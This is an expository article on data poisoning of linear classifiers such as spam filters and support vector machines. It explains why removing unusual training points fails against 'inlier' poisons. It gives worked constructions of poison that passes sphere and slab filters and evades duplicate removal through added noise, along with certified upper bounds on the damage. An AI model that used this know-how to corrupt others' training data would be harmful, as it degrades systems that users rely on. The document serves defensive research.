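# Inlier poisons: why removing unusual training points fails to stop data poisoning

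## Data poisoning and the case for discarding unusual points

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. It is possible because many systems learn from data that strangers supply. A spam filter retrains on incoming mail, a malware detector on files from infected machines, and anyone who can send an email or open an account can add to the training data. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which the attacker sends spam full of words that occur in ordinary mail, and the filter, after retraining on it, blocks ordinary mail.

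A common defence against data poisoning is to clean the data before training with a sanitizer, a filter that scores how unusual each training point is and discards those that score above a threshold. Its success depends on whether harmful points have to be unusual, and by what measure.

### Training as a game

Most of the theory concerns a linear classifier with two classes. Each training point has a vector of features x (word counts, say, or pixel brightnesses) and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The model is a vector of weights θ, and its prediction is the sign of the inner product θ·x. Training picks the θ with the smallest average loss over the training points, usually with an added penalty on large weights. The loss measures how badly θ fits a single point. Support vector machines, the classifiers that much of this work attacks, use the hinge loss:

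ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

The hinge loss is zero when a point lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare (y θ·x ≥ 1). On the wrong side, it grows linearly without limit. An attacker can exploit this because a single badly misplaced point can contribute more hinge loss than hundreds of ordinary ones, and training will move the boundary to reduce that loss. Test error, by contrast, counts a misclassified point as one mistake however far it lies from the boundary. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that one poisoned point can in some cases change an unfiltered model arbitrarily.

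*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treats poisoning as a game, as the same three researchers had done earlier. The attacker sees n clean training points and adds εn poisoned ones, where ε, the poison fraction, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are poisoned, runs a sanitizer, and trains on what is left. The attacker wants the resulting model to have high test error, while the defender wants to keep it low. On the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails in this version, a poison fraction of 3% means the attacker adds about 124 emails.

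The attacker in this game also knows the defender's training procedure and, in the 2018 version, the test set. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers may know less, but they can often reverse-engineer the details, and security engineers have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy.

The attacker is weaker in one respect, because they can add points but cannot alter existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing out that systems collect new reviews, claims and feedback all the time. Adding data may therefore take no more than a user account, while changing stored data requires breaking into the system first. In other work the attacker has different powers. In a label-flip attack, they change labels and leave the features alone. In a clean-label attack, they do roughly the reverse, changing the features but keeping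 labels that a human would judge correct.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error rate over the whole test distribution. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, a spammer may want only their own messages marked as legitimate. Targeted attacks need less control over the training set because they can leave most of the model unchanged. The linear theory mostly concerns indiscriminate attacks, where a few percent of the data must spoil predictions throughout the test distribution.

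### Five ways to score a point

A sanitizer needs a score function, which uses a point's features and label to calculate how anomalous the point is. Koh and colleagues tested five score functions. In the formulas below, c is the centre (the mean feature vector) of the point's labelled class, and c′ is the centre of the other class.

- The sphere sanitizer uses ‖x − c‖, the straight-line distance from the point to its class centre. Some papers call it the L2 defence.
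- The slab sanitizer uses |(c − c′)·(x − c)|. It projects the point onto the line joining the two centres and measures how far along that line it lies from its own centre. Displacement in any other direction costs nothing, on the theory that this line is the direction that matters for telling the classes apart.
- The loss sanitizer uses ℓ(θ₀; x, y), where θ₀ is a model trained on all the data with nothing removed. For linear models this resembles the slab, except that training picks the relevant direction.
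- The singular-value sanitizer uses ‖x − Px‖, where P projects onto a low-dimensional subspace that captures most of the variation in the data. The assumption is that clean data lie near such a subspace and poison sticks out of it.
- The k-nearest-neighbour sanitizer uses the distance from the point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with k = 5 in these experiments.

There are many related defences. One for regression, *Trim*, fits a model to part of the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) treats it as the state of the art for defending regression.

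A score becomes a filter once the defender picks a threshold. The sanitizer keeps any point that scores below it, and all such points, including ones nobody has submitted yet, make up the feasible set. Defenders usually set the threshold by deciding how much data they are willing to lose. Koh and colleagues discard the highest-scoring 5% of each class; Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example. A lower threshold gives the attacker fewer options but also discards more good data. In the Enron case, a 5% cut removes about 210 emails, more than the 124 the attacker wrote, so it would remove all the poison if the poisoned emails had the highest scores.

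Points in the feasible set must also be valid for the input format. For example, word counts must be non-negative whole numbers, and pixel values must stay in range.

An inlier poison is a poisoned point inside the feasible set. The term means nothing until one names the sanitizer, because the five scores measure different things. Suppose that the positive class has its centre at (2, 0) and the negative class at (−2, 0), that the clean data lie close to the horizontal axis, and that the fitted model is θ₀ = (½, 0). Fix the thresholds at 3 for the sphere, 6 for the slab, 0.75 for the loss and 2 for the distance from the axis, which plays the part of the low-dimensional subspace. Now take three points, all with the label +1:

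| Point | Sphere | Slab | Loss | Singular-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 5, discard | 0, keep | 0, keep | 5, discard |
| (0, 0) | 2, keep | 8, discard | 1, discard | 0, keep |
| (4.5, 0) | 2.5, keep | 10, discard | 0, keep | 0, keep |

The first point is far from its class centre but directly above it, and the slab score ignores vertical distance. The second lies midway between the classes, still inside the sphere. The third is too far along the line for the slab, but it is far out on the correct side, so the model fits it perfectly. Each point is an inlier for at least two of these sanitizers and an outlier for at least one. Whether a point is discarded also depends on its label. If the third point were labelled −1, its distance from its class centre would rise from 2.5 to 6.5, and the sphere sanitizer would discard it.

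Koh and colleagues are interested in datasets too large for anyone to read, so little of this depends on how a point looks to a person. They accept that a feasible email might be a bag of words that matches no grammatical sentence.

### The defender's argument

The case for sanitizing rests on three premises.

1. A point that harms the model must differ from clean data.
2. The difference shows in the sanitizer's score.
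3. The score stays reliable when the defender computes it from poisoned data.

If all three hold, discarding the high-scoring points removes the harm.

There are good reasons to believe premise (1). If the attacker drew their points from the clean distribution, the defender would have a slightly larger clean dataset and would learn nearly the same model. To move the boundary, the attacker has to add points that differ from the clean data, and because they control only a few percent of the points, each one needs a large effect. In a linear model, the obvious way to get a large effect is to place points far from the clean data, because the loss on a point can grow with the size of θ·x.

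Paudice and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that has two features and 25 clean points per class. An attacker can place one point anywhere between −4 and 4 on each feature, and moves it step by step to increase the model's error on held-out data. The point moves away from the clean data until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. Even with that limit, it looks quite unlike the clean points with the same label.

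Premise (2) is about particular scores, and the argument for it is most direct for the loss score. Poisoned points are supposed to conflict with the clean data, so a model fitted mostly to clean data should fit them badly. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017) proposed checking for this during retraining. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the smallest loss on poisoned inputs was clearly above the largest normal loss. However, nothing in that experiment required the attack to keep the loss low.

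The best support for premise (3) is arithmetic. A class centre is an average over many points, so a small minority cannot move it far. Suppose the classes are equal in size, the attacker puts a 3% poison fraction entirely into one of them, and every poisoned point lies within the sphere's radius of the clean centre. The centre then moves by less than 6% of that radius. Points much further out would move it more, but the sphere sanitizer discards those.

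Some defenders avoid relying on premise (3) by fitting the filter to data the attacker cannot influence. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) builds its sphere and slab filters from a clean initial dataset, and Paudice and colleagues assume a small trusted sample. This helps when such data exist, but they can be expensive or impossible to collect, and a defender with plenty of them could train on those alone. Most of the problems with premise (3) arise with refitted sanitizers, which estimate their parameters from the clean and poisoned data together.

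### Where the argument works

The argument is nearly right for random errors. A faulty sensor or a careless typist makes mistakes that are independent of one another and of the filter. The filter gives large errors high anomaly scores and removes them. Small errors remain, but each has little effect on the model, and because they are uncoordinated, they tend to push it in different directions. They also don't cluster together and make each other look normal. Koh and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of these filters, agree that anomaly detectors suit this kind of problem.

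Filtering also works against attackers who behave as if no filter existed, as most published attacks did for some years. The so-called optimal attacks solve a two-level problem in which the attacker chooses the poisoned points that maximise error on held-out data, given that the defender will then choose the θ that minimises training loss. The points only have to be valid inputs. Paudice and colleagues ran such an attack against linear classifiers, with and without outlier filters. In distinguishing a handwritten 1 from a 7, with 800 training images, a poison fraction of 20% raised test error from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter. With a good nearest-neighbour filter, the error was about 7%. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the attack raised error from 11.2% to 19.5% without a filter, and the nearest-neighbour filters held it to between 11% and 12%.

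These effects are large, although 7% is still nearly double the clean error on the digits, and the filters were trained on trusted data. Koh and colleagues later reported a similar result without trusted data, with none of the existing attacks they tried getting past the sanitizers they considered.

A cruder attack was harder to filter. When Paudice and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen Spambase emails, again at 20%, error rose only to 18.0%, but filtering reduced it only to 14.9%. A mislabelled email keeps the features of a real email, and on average it lies closer to the genuine points of its new class than an optimised poison point does. The researchers concluded that there is a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection, and that attack models should include it. This is more cautious than premise (1), which treats damage and detectability as going together.

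### Early history

According to Koh and colleagues, the term "data sanitization" entered machine learning through *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008), a paper on intrusion detection. The paper concerns a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal and misses it from then on. Labelling hundreds of hours of packets by hand to prevent this was impractical.

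Cretu and colleagues assumed that any particular attack is rare and brief, so it appears in only a few short stretches of a long enough recording. They cut 300 hours of traffic into slices, three hours long in the best-performing version, and trained a small model on each. Each model then classified every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. A packet's score was the weighted share of models that labeled it abnormal. They removed packets that scored above a threshold and trained the final detector on the rest as examples of normal traffic. Without this filtering, Anagram, a detector that inspects packet contents, caught none of the 99 attack packets in one web host's test traffic. With filtering, it caught all of them, while its false alarm rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%.

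The score here is a vote, whereas later work used a distance or a loss, but the reasoning is the same and also depends on premise (3). *Data Sanitization*, an earlier and shorter paper by the group, had already noted that the method is vulnerable to an attack that lasts long enough to reach every slice. In the 2008 paper, the group tested this by inserting one attack packet into every slice and into the data used for the final model. Detection on the same host fell from 100% to 29%, because each of the voting models had learned that packet as ordinary traffic. As a remedy, the group proposed that separate sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, since few attackers could saturate all of the sites at once.

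## Why an influential point need not look unusual

Premise (1), that a harmful point must differ from clean data, is based on confusing a point's score with its influence, which is how much the fitted model changes when the point is added to the training set. A sanitizer computes scores even though the defender cares about influence.

The two-dimensional example above shows that a point can be unusual without influencing the model. The slab sanitizer discarded the point (4.5, 0), but the hinge loss there stays at zero under any small change in the weights, so including the point would not have changed the model. The loss sanitizer discarded (0, 0), where θ·x is zero whatever the weights are, so training cannot reduce the loss there by moving the boundary. Discarding these points does the defender little good. An attacker wants points that influence the model without getting a high score from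 the sanitizer.

### The influence formula

The direct way to measure a point's influence is to train the model with and without it, but this is slow if one wants the answer for every point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid the retraining with an approximation from robust statistics. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, which minimise the average training loss. Now add the loss on one further point (x, y), multiplied by a small weight t. For a single extra point in a dataset of n, t is about 1/n. The influence of the point is the rate at which the fitted weights move as t increases from zero:

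influence(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the point's loss with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average training loss at θ̂.

At θ̂, the gradient of the average training loss is zero. Adding the extra point moves the minimum to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of the average loss plus t∇ℓ is zero. If Δ is small, the gradient of the average loss there is roughly HΔ. So HΔ + t∇ℓ ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −tH⁻¹∇ℓ, and dividing by t gives the formula. This derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and a single well-defined minimum, so that H has an inverse.

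The gradient measures how hard the point pulls on the weights. It points in the direction that raises the loss on (x, y) fastest, and the minus sign makes this a pull towards weights that fit the point better. For logistic regression, a close relative of the support vector machine, the gradient is −p·y·x, where p is the probability the model gives the wrong label. A point therefore pulls hard if the model fits it badly or if its feature vector is long. Koh and Liang note that the factor p gives points with high training loss more influence. Outliers can therefore dominate the fit, which makes premise (1) partly true.

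The Hessian, H, measures how steeply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move in a given direction. In directions where the data vary a lot, the loss rises quickly and a training point hardly moves the weights. In directions where the data vary little, a point with the same size of gradient moves them much further. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equal gradients move the weights 100 times further in the second. The sphere score treats all directions alike, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

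Koh and Liang tested whether the Hessian matters by leaving it out. Using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, they estimated how much each training image helped or hurt the model on a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s.

A large change in the weights does not necessarily harm the model, because the change may lie in a direction that barely affects the loss on test points. The effect on the loss at a test point is the dot product of the influence on the weights and the gradient of the loss at that test point. For an indiscriminate attack, the relevant gradient is the average over the test distribution.

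The formula describes infinitesimal changes, so its accuracy for real changes has to be tested. For logistic regression on all ten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of removing single points closely matched the effects of retraining without them. The formula considerably overestimated influence for a support vector machine, whose hinge loss has no second derivative at its corner and a second derivative of zero elsewhere. When they smoothed the corner slightly, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.95. These results don't guarantee accuracy when hundreds of points are added at once, and Koh and Liang leave larger changes to the model as an open question.

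They also used influence to attack a classifier of dogs and fish, a large pretrained network whose last layer alone was retrained, on 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the network classified correctly, they looked for a change to a single training image that would flip the prediction. The change had to be so small that the altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Changing one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%), and changing ten per test image flipped all but one.

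In pixel space, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and its class centre, so a sphere sanitizer working on pixels would have given them nearly the same scores before and after. Other sanitizers may find the attack easier to detect. In feature space, the vectors from the network's last layer before classification, the images moved about as far as that average distance, and Koh and Liang accept that a defender might detect the attack there. The most effective images to alter were also ambiguous or mislabelled, and the model already had high loss on them.

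### Capping the influence of one point

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to poisoning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and took what is essentially its first derivative. Let T(F) be the estimate from a distribution F. Replace a small share t of F with a lump of probability at x, written δₓ, and see how fast the estimate moves:

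IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

For an estimator that minimises an average loss, this is the same expression as before, the negative of the inverse Hessian times the gradient. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest value of ‖IF(x)‖ over all x. It measures the most that a tiny amount of contamination can shift the estimate, per unit of contamination.

The mean is the simplest case. It minimises the average of ½‖x − θ‖², whose gradient is θ − x and whose Hessian is the identity matrix, so the influence of a point is x minus the mean. Since x can be arbitrarily far from the mean, the gross-error sensitivity is infinite. *G-Exponential Families through Probability Coordinates* (2026) uses the Gaussian mean as its standard example of unbounded influence. The usual remedy is to change the loss so that no point can have a large gradient. For the estimators that *Weak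 Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) considers, finite gross-error sensitivity requires a bounded gradient.

A sphere sanitizer achieves the same thing by discarding points. If it keeps only points within a radius r of the class centre, no surviving point can have an influence greater than about r on the class mean. For the class mean, a point's sphere score equals the size of its influence. This is the most favourable case for premise (1), because the sanitizer scores exactly what the defender cares about.

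However, a larger radius loosens the cap, and the radius has to be large enough to keep the clean data. Suppose the clean points have unit variance in each of d dimensions. A point's squared distance from the centre is then a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √d. An algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins by discarding any point too far from too many of the others. With high probability this step removes no clean points, but the points it keeps may still lie at a distance of order √d from the centre, times a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

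The cap also limits each point separately. If a poison fraction ε of points all sit at distance r in the same direction, their effects add up and the class mean moves by rε/(1 + ε), or roughly ε√d when r is near √d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use this construction to show why discarding distant points is not enough in high dimensions. The outliers can move the mean far even though no procedure can identify them individually.

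### A worked example

For example, a classifier might have to separate two equally common classes in 10,000 dimensions, each a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, with centres 4 apart. It computes the mean of each class's training points and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Its weight vector is therefore the difference between the two means, and its boundary passes through their midpoint. The clean data contain a million points per class, which makes the computed means almost exact.

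Only two directions matter for the calculation. The first coordinate runs along the line between the centres, which are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Before poisoning, each centre is 2 units from the boundary. The classifier misclassifies a point when the point's random deviation towards the boundary exceeds 2 standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time.

The attacker adds 30,000 points to each class, a poison fraction of 3%. Each point is at distance 100 from its class centre, in a direction perpendicular to the line between the centres. The poison points labelled +1 are at (2, 100), and those labelled −1 are in the opposite direction, at (−2, −100).

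The defender uses an oracle sanitizer, which takes its class centres from the clean distribution so that poison cannot move them. A slab refitted to the poisoned data would tilt towards this poison and expose it. Clean points lie about 100 from their centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a poisoned point is at about the median distance. A sphere that discards the furthest 5% of clean points has a radius of about 101.2 and keeps all the poison. The poison has no displacement along the line between the centres, so its slab score is zero, which is lower than the score of practically every clean point. Each poisoned point is therefore an inlier for both sanitizers.

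Each class mean now moves by 30,000 × 100 / 1,030,000 = 2.91. The new means are (2, 2.91) and (−2, −2.91), and the difference between them is (4, 5.83), a vector of length 7.07. The boundary still passes through the midpoint, but it has rotated by 55 degrees. The true centre of the positive class, still at (2, 0), is now only (4 × 2)/7.07 = 1.13 units from it. Clean test points have the same random variation as before, so a deviation of 1.13 is enough to cause an error, and the error rate rises from 2.3% to 12.9%. (Clean points that the sanitizer discards would make the shift slightly larger.)

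The boundary rotated because the attacker moved the two means in opposite directions. Moving both the same way would have left the difference between them at (4, 0), and the boundary would not have rotated.

Tightening the sphere does not help much. A radius just below 100 would remove the poison, but also half of the clean data. The attacker could then place the poison at distance 98, closer to the centre than 99.8% of clean points, and the error rate would still reach 12.6%.

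The number of dimensions matters a great deal. In 100 dimensions, clean points lie about 10 from their centre, so poison at a typical distance moves each mean by only 0.29, and the error rises from 2.3% to 2.4%. The same calculation for other dimensions, with the poison fraction and the distance between the centres unchanged, gives:

| Dimensions | Typical distance from centre | Shift of each mean | Error after poisoning |
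|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.29 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.92 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.91 | 12.9% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 9.21 | 33.6% |

The extra dimensions do not help to tell the classes apart. They make clean points lie further from their centre, so the defender must accept a larger sphere, while the distance between the classes stays at 4. Steinhardt and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why a dataset of film reviews, with 89,527 word features, leaves an attacker more room than images of digits do. Features in real data are often correlated, so their number is only a rough guide to how much room the attacker has. That depends on the total spread of a class compared with the distance between the classes.

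A point's influence also depends on the classifier. A support vector machine fitted to the clean data would put these poisoned points well on the correct side of its boundary. Their hinge loss and gradient would both be zero, so they would have no influence on that model, and the attacker would need to choose different points. The sphere and slab sanitizers can't account for this, because they give a point the same score whatever model the defender trains.

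### Would a more robust average help?

Replacing the mean with an estimator whose gross-error sensitivity is finite without any filter may not help the defender. One such estimator is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is. The pulls of the clean points mostly cancel, but those of the poison do not, so in the 10,000-dimensional example the poison moves each class's geometric median by 3.0, slightly more than it moves the mean.

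Taking the median of each feature separately works better if the attacker displaces the poison in only one feature, since that median would move by about 0.04. But the attacker can instead displace the poison by one standard deviation in each of the 9,999 features at right angles to the line between the centres. The poison's distance is still 100, and the small shifts in the medians combine to about 3.8. Diakonikolas and Kane show that both estimators can have errors of order ε√d.

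These estimators do protect against a few extreme values, as classical theory requires. Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, point out that the theory usually models contamination as independent draws from some unknown distribution, whereas an adversary can look at the whole dataset and coordinate the changes. They study an attacker who may alter every point slightly, within a limit on the total change, and find a trade-off in which the estimators that best resist this attacker protect poorly against outliers. The trade-off may not hold for an attacker who can only add points, but it suggests that protection against outliers is a poor guide to protection against coordinated changes.

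### The objection that the points share a direction

A defender might reply that the poison in the example is not typical. Every poisoned point lies 100 standard deviations out along the same axis, and no clean point comes close.

Poison that moves the class mean this far does have to be unusual as a group. If 30,000 points came from the clean distribution, they would pull in scattered directions and largely cancel out, moving the mean by only about 0.017 instead of 2.91. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the harmful case as a "conspiracy" of outliers. It shows up in the covariance of the data, where the variance along the poisoned axis rises from 1 to about 284.

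A poisoned point taken alone can't be identified by its distance along one axis, because every clean point is also about 100 standard deviations out along the line from the class centre through that point. The poisoned axis stands out only to someone who already knows which one it is. If a defender tests a few axes chosen in advance, the attacker can escape detection by using another. Testing every axis would flag all the clean points too.

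For example, the attacker can take one clean point from the positive class and submit 30,000 copies of it. For the negative class, the attacker submits copies of a point displaced from that class's centre by the same amount in the opposite direction. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, this point is just as likely under the clean distribution. The damage is practically the same as before. A filter that applies a fixed score to each point separately cannot remove the copies in the positive class without also removing the clean original, because they are identical.

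A defender can easily find and delete exact copies, but Koh and colleagues observe that the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each one. More noise hides the group better but weakens the attack. If half of each point's squared distance comes from the shared direction and half from a random direction of its own, each point is still 100 from its centre, but the means move by 2.06 instead of 2.91, and the error rate is 8.2% instead of 12.9%. If the directions are entirely random, the error rate stays at 2.3%.

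## The most damage possible inside a sphere and a slab

The poison in the 10,000-dimensional example gets past both a sphere and a slab, but some other poison might do more harm. Testing more attacks can't rule this out, because a stronger one may remain untried. Steinhardt and colleagues computed a certificate, which is an upper limit on the damage that any set of points inside the feasible set can do. Their method also produces an actual attack, so the greatest possible damage lies somewhere between the damage from that attack and the certificate.

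### From test loss to a game

The defender wants to know the highest test loss an attacker can cause by choosing εn poisoned points, after the model is trained on the filtered mixture. Computing this exactly is infeasible in general, because every change to the poison also changes the trained model. The problem is hard even when the attacker can only change labels and wants to flip the prediction on one test point. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that measuring a dataset's robustness to this attacker is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

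Steinhardt and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data.
2. They add the loss on the poisoned points. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. They let the defender train on all the clean data, including points that the sanitizer would have discarded, together with whatever poison passes.

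After these changes, the attacker tries to maximise the same quantity that training minimises. Write L(θ) for the average loss on the clean data and F for the feasible set. The worst case is then the minimax loss

M = max over poison in F, min over θ, of [L(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where the sum runs over the εn poisoned points.

In this formula, the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender then fits θ to it. If the defender had to fix θ first, the attacker could do at least as much damage. The attacker's choice would also be simple, namely to find the feasible point with the largest loss under θ and submit εn copies of it. This gives the bound

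U(θ) = L(θ) + ε × max over F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

M is at most U(θ) for every θ, so any θ gives a valid certificate. The task is to find a θ that makes U(θ) low.

In the two-dimensional example above, the class centres are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the sphere and slab have thresholds of 3 and 6. Suppose that every clean point sits exactly at its class centre and that ε is 3%. A point labelled +1 passes the slab only if its first coordinate is at least 0.5. With the weights (½, 0), the clean loss is zero and the worst feasible point has a loss of 0.75, so U is 0.03 × 0.75 = 0.0225. With the weights (2, 0), even the worst feasible point has zero loss, so U falls to zero. If training allows weights that large, no attack inside this feasible set can raise the clean loss.

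With a slab threshold of 12, the attacker can place a point labelled +1 at (−1, 0), on the wrong side of the boundary. Larger weights now increase the loss on that point, and the weights (½, 0) give the lowest certificate, 0.045.

### An attack and a certificate from one procedure

The algorithm lowers U(θ) over εn rounds. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the largest loss under the current θ and adds it to the attack. It records U(θ) if this is the lowest value so far. It then moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point. After the last round, the lowest recorded value, U*, is the certificate.

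For the hinge loss, the worst feasible point is the one with the smallest y θ·x. Finding it means minimising a linear function over the intersection of a ball and a slab, once for each label. Standard solvers do this quickly.

Let A be the training loss after the defender fits a model to the clean data and this attack. M covers this attack, so A ≤ M ≤ U*. The gap between A and U* depends on the algorithm's regret, a standard measure in online learning. Let f_t(θ) be the clean loss of θ plus ε times its loss on the point from round t. The regret is the sum of f_t(θ_t) over all rounds, where θ_t is the algorithm's model in round t, minus the smallest sum that any single θ could achieve.

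Now divide both sums by the number of rounds, εn. In the first sum, each point was the worst one for the model of its round, so f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t), and the average is at least U*. In the second, each point carries a weight of ε/(εn) = 1/n, so the average is exactly the training loss on the clean data and the attack together. Its minimum is A. Therefore

U* − A ≤ regret / (εn)

With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn). So on a large dataset, the attack comes close to the worst possible value of the minimax loss, and the certificate is barely above that value.

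### What the certificate assumes

The loss must be convex in θ, which rules out bad local minima. The hinge loss is convex, but a deep network's loss is not, so an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds would then be invalid, although their method could still generate attacks.

The argument also needs a feasible set that the attacker cannot change, which an oracle sanitizer provides. (When the same researchers refitted the sphere and slab to the poisoned data, far stronger attacks became possible.)

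Step 1 assumes that the model does not overfit. If the weight vector is no longer than ρ and no feature vector is longer than R, the gap between clean training loss and test loss is of order ρR/√n, so a defender can shrink it by penalising large weights. With few examples and many features, the gap can be large. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish images with 1,800 training images and 2,048 features, with no sanitizer in place. A 3% poison fraction raised the error on clean training images to only 6.5%, while the error on test images reached 31.8%. The attacker had access to the test images, and the attack had in effect overfitted to them.

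Step 3 is harmless only if the discarded clean points matter little. That is less certain when 30% of points are removed, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' illustration, but removing fewer weakens the certificate.

Computing the certificate requires clean data, which a defender under attack presumably lacks. The researchers therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

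### Results for images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues first applied the method to two image datasets, Dogfish and MNIST-1-7, using a support vector machine defended by an oracle sphere and slab. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s. None of the attacks they tried raised test error above 4% on either dataset, even at a poison fraction of 30%, or about 3,900 images for MNIST-1-7. The certificates were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. They are stated as error rates because any misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is at least the error rate.

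The attack's training loss matched the certificate on both datasets, as the regret argument predicts. The model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small poison fractions, so adding the poison's loss in step 2 made little difference. On MNIST-1-7, most of the poison was close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set. Two simpler attacks, one that flipped labels and one that moved points by gradient descent, did noticeably less damage, so a defender who had tested only those would have underestimated the risk.

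Text is harder to analyse because word counts must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional counts when computing the certificate. This enlarges the feasible set, so the certificate remains valid but becomes looser. The attack still needs whole-number counts because it must consist of possible documents. For the Enron emails, the researchers used an approximate integer solver, and for the much larger IMDB collection of film reviews, they rounded fractional counts at random. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging document, and a wide gap remained between attack and certificate on both datasets.

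The attacks still succeeded. On IMDB, which has 25,000 training reviews, a 3% poison fraction raised test error from 12% to 23%. Because of the gap, we don't know how much worse an attack could be, but the poison that caused the 23% error consisted of word counts that passed the filter. The defender also had the true class centres, which no real defender has.

Enron was also much easier to attack than the images. Suya and colleagues later tested a sphere and slab on it, again with 3% poison. The attack raised error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the sanitizers and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them, so the sanitizers prevented only about a fifth of the damage.

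### What makes a dataset defensible

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant words, which, like the extra dimensions in the Gaussian example, enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes apart. In MNIST-1-7, the class centres are far apart compared with the width of the slab, which leaves little room for a harmful point. This explanation fits the four datasets, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not vary one factor at a time.

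Suya and colleagues examined the question more systematically. They ran four published attacks at a poison fraction of 3%, with no sanitizer, so that the poison only had to be valid input. On any one dataset the attacks mostly performed alike, while the datasets differed enormously. The researchers then measured two ratios along the weight vector of the clean model. The first divides the distance between the class means by the standard deviation within the classes. The second divides the same distance by the width of the feasible set. For a support vector machine, the results were:

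| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

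The rise in error on IMDB comes from Koh and colleagues, whose attack also had to get past sanitizers, so an unfiltered attack might do more damage. Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33 points.

The two ratios correspond to the two terms of U(θ). Suya and colleagues evaluate a version of U at the clean model, replacing the worst feasible loss with a looser upper bound that depends only on the width of the feasible set. For the hinge loss, ignoring the penalty on large weights, the error after any attack is then at most the clean loss plus ε(1 + width). Compact, well-separated classes reduce the clean loss, and a narrow feasible set reduces the ε(1 + width) term.

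The best attack is known exactly for a one-dimensional problem with two equally common Gaussian classes of the same spread, features between −u and u, and a model that can only choose a cut-off and which side of it to call positive. The attack puts all its points at the two ends of the range with the wrong labels. If u is large enough for the poison to outweigh the clean data, the model swaps its two sides and a clean error rate of e becomes 1 − e. Otherwise the attack can only shift the cut-off, which causes few errors when few clean points lie near it.

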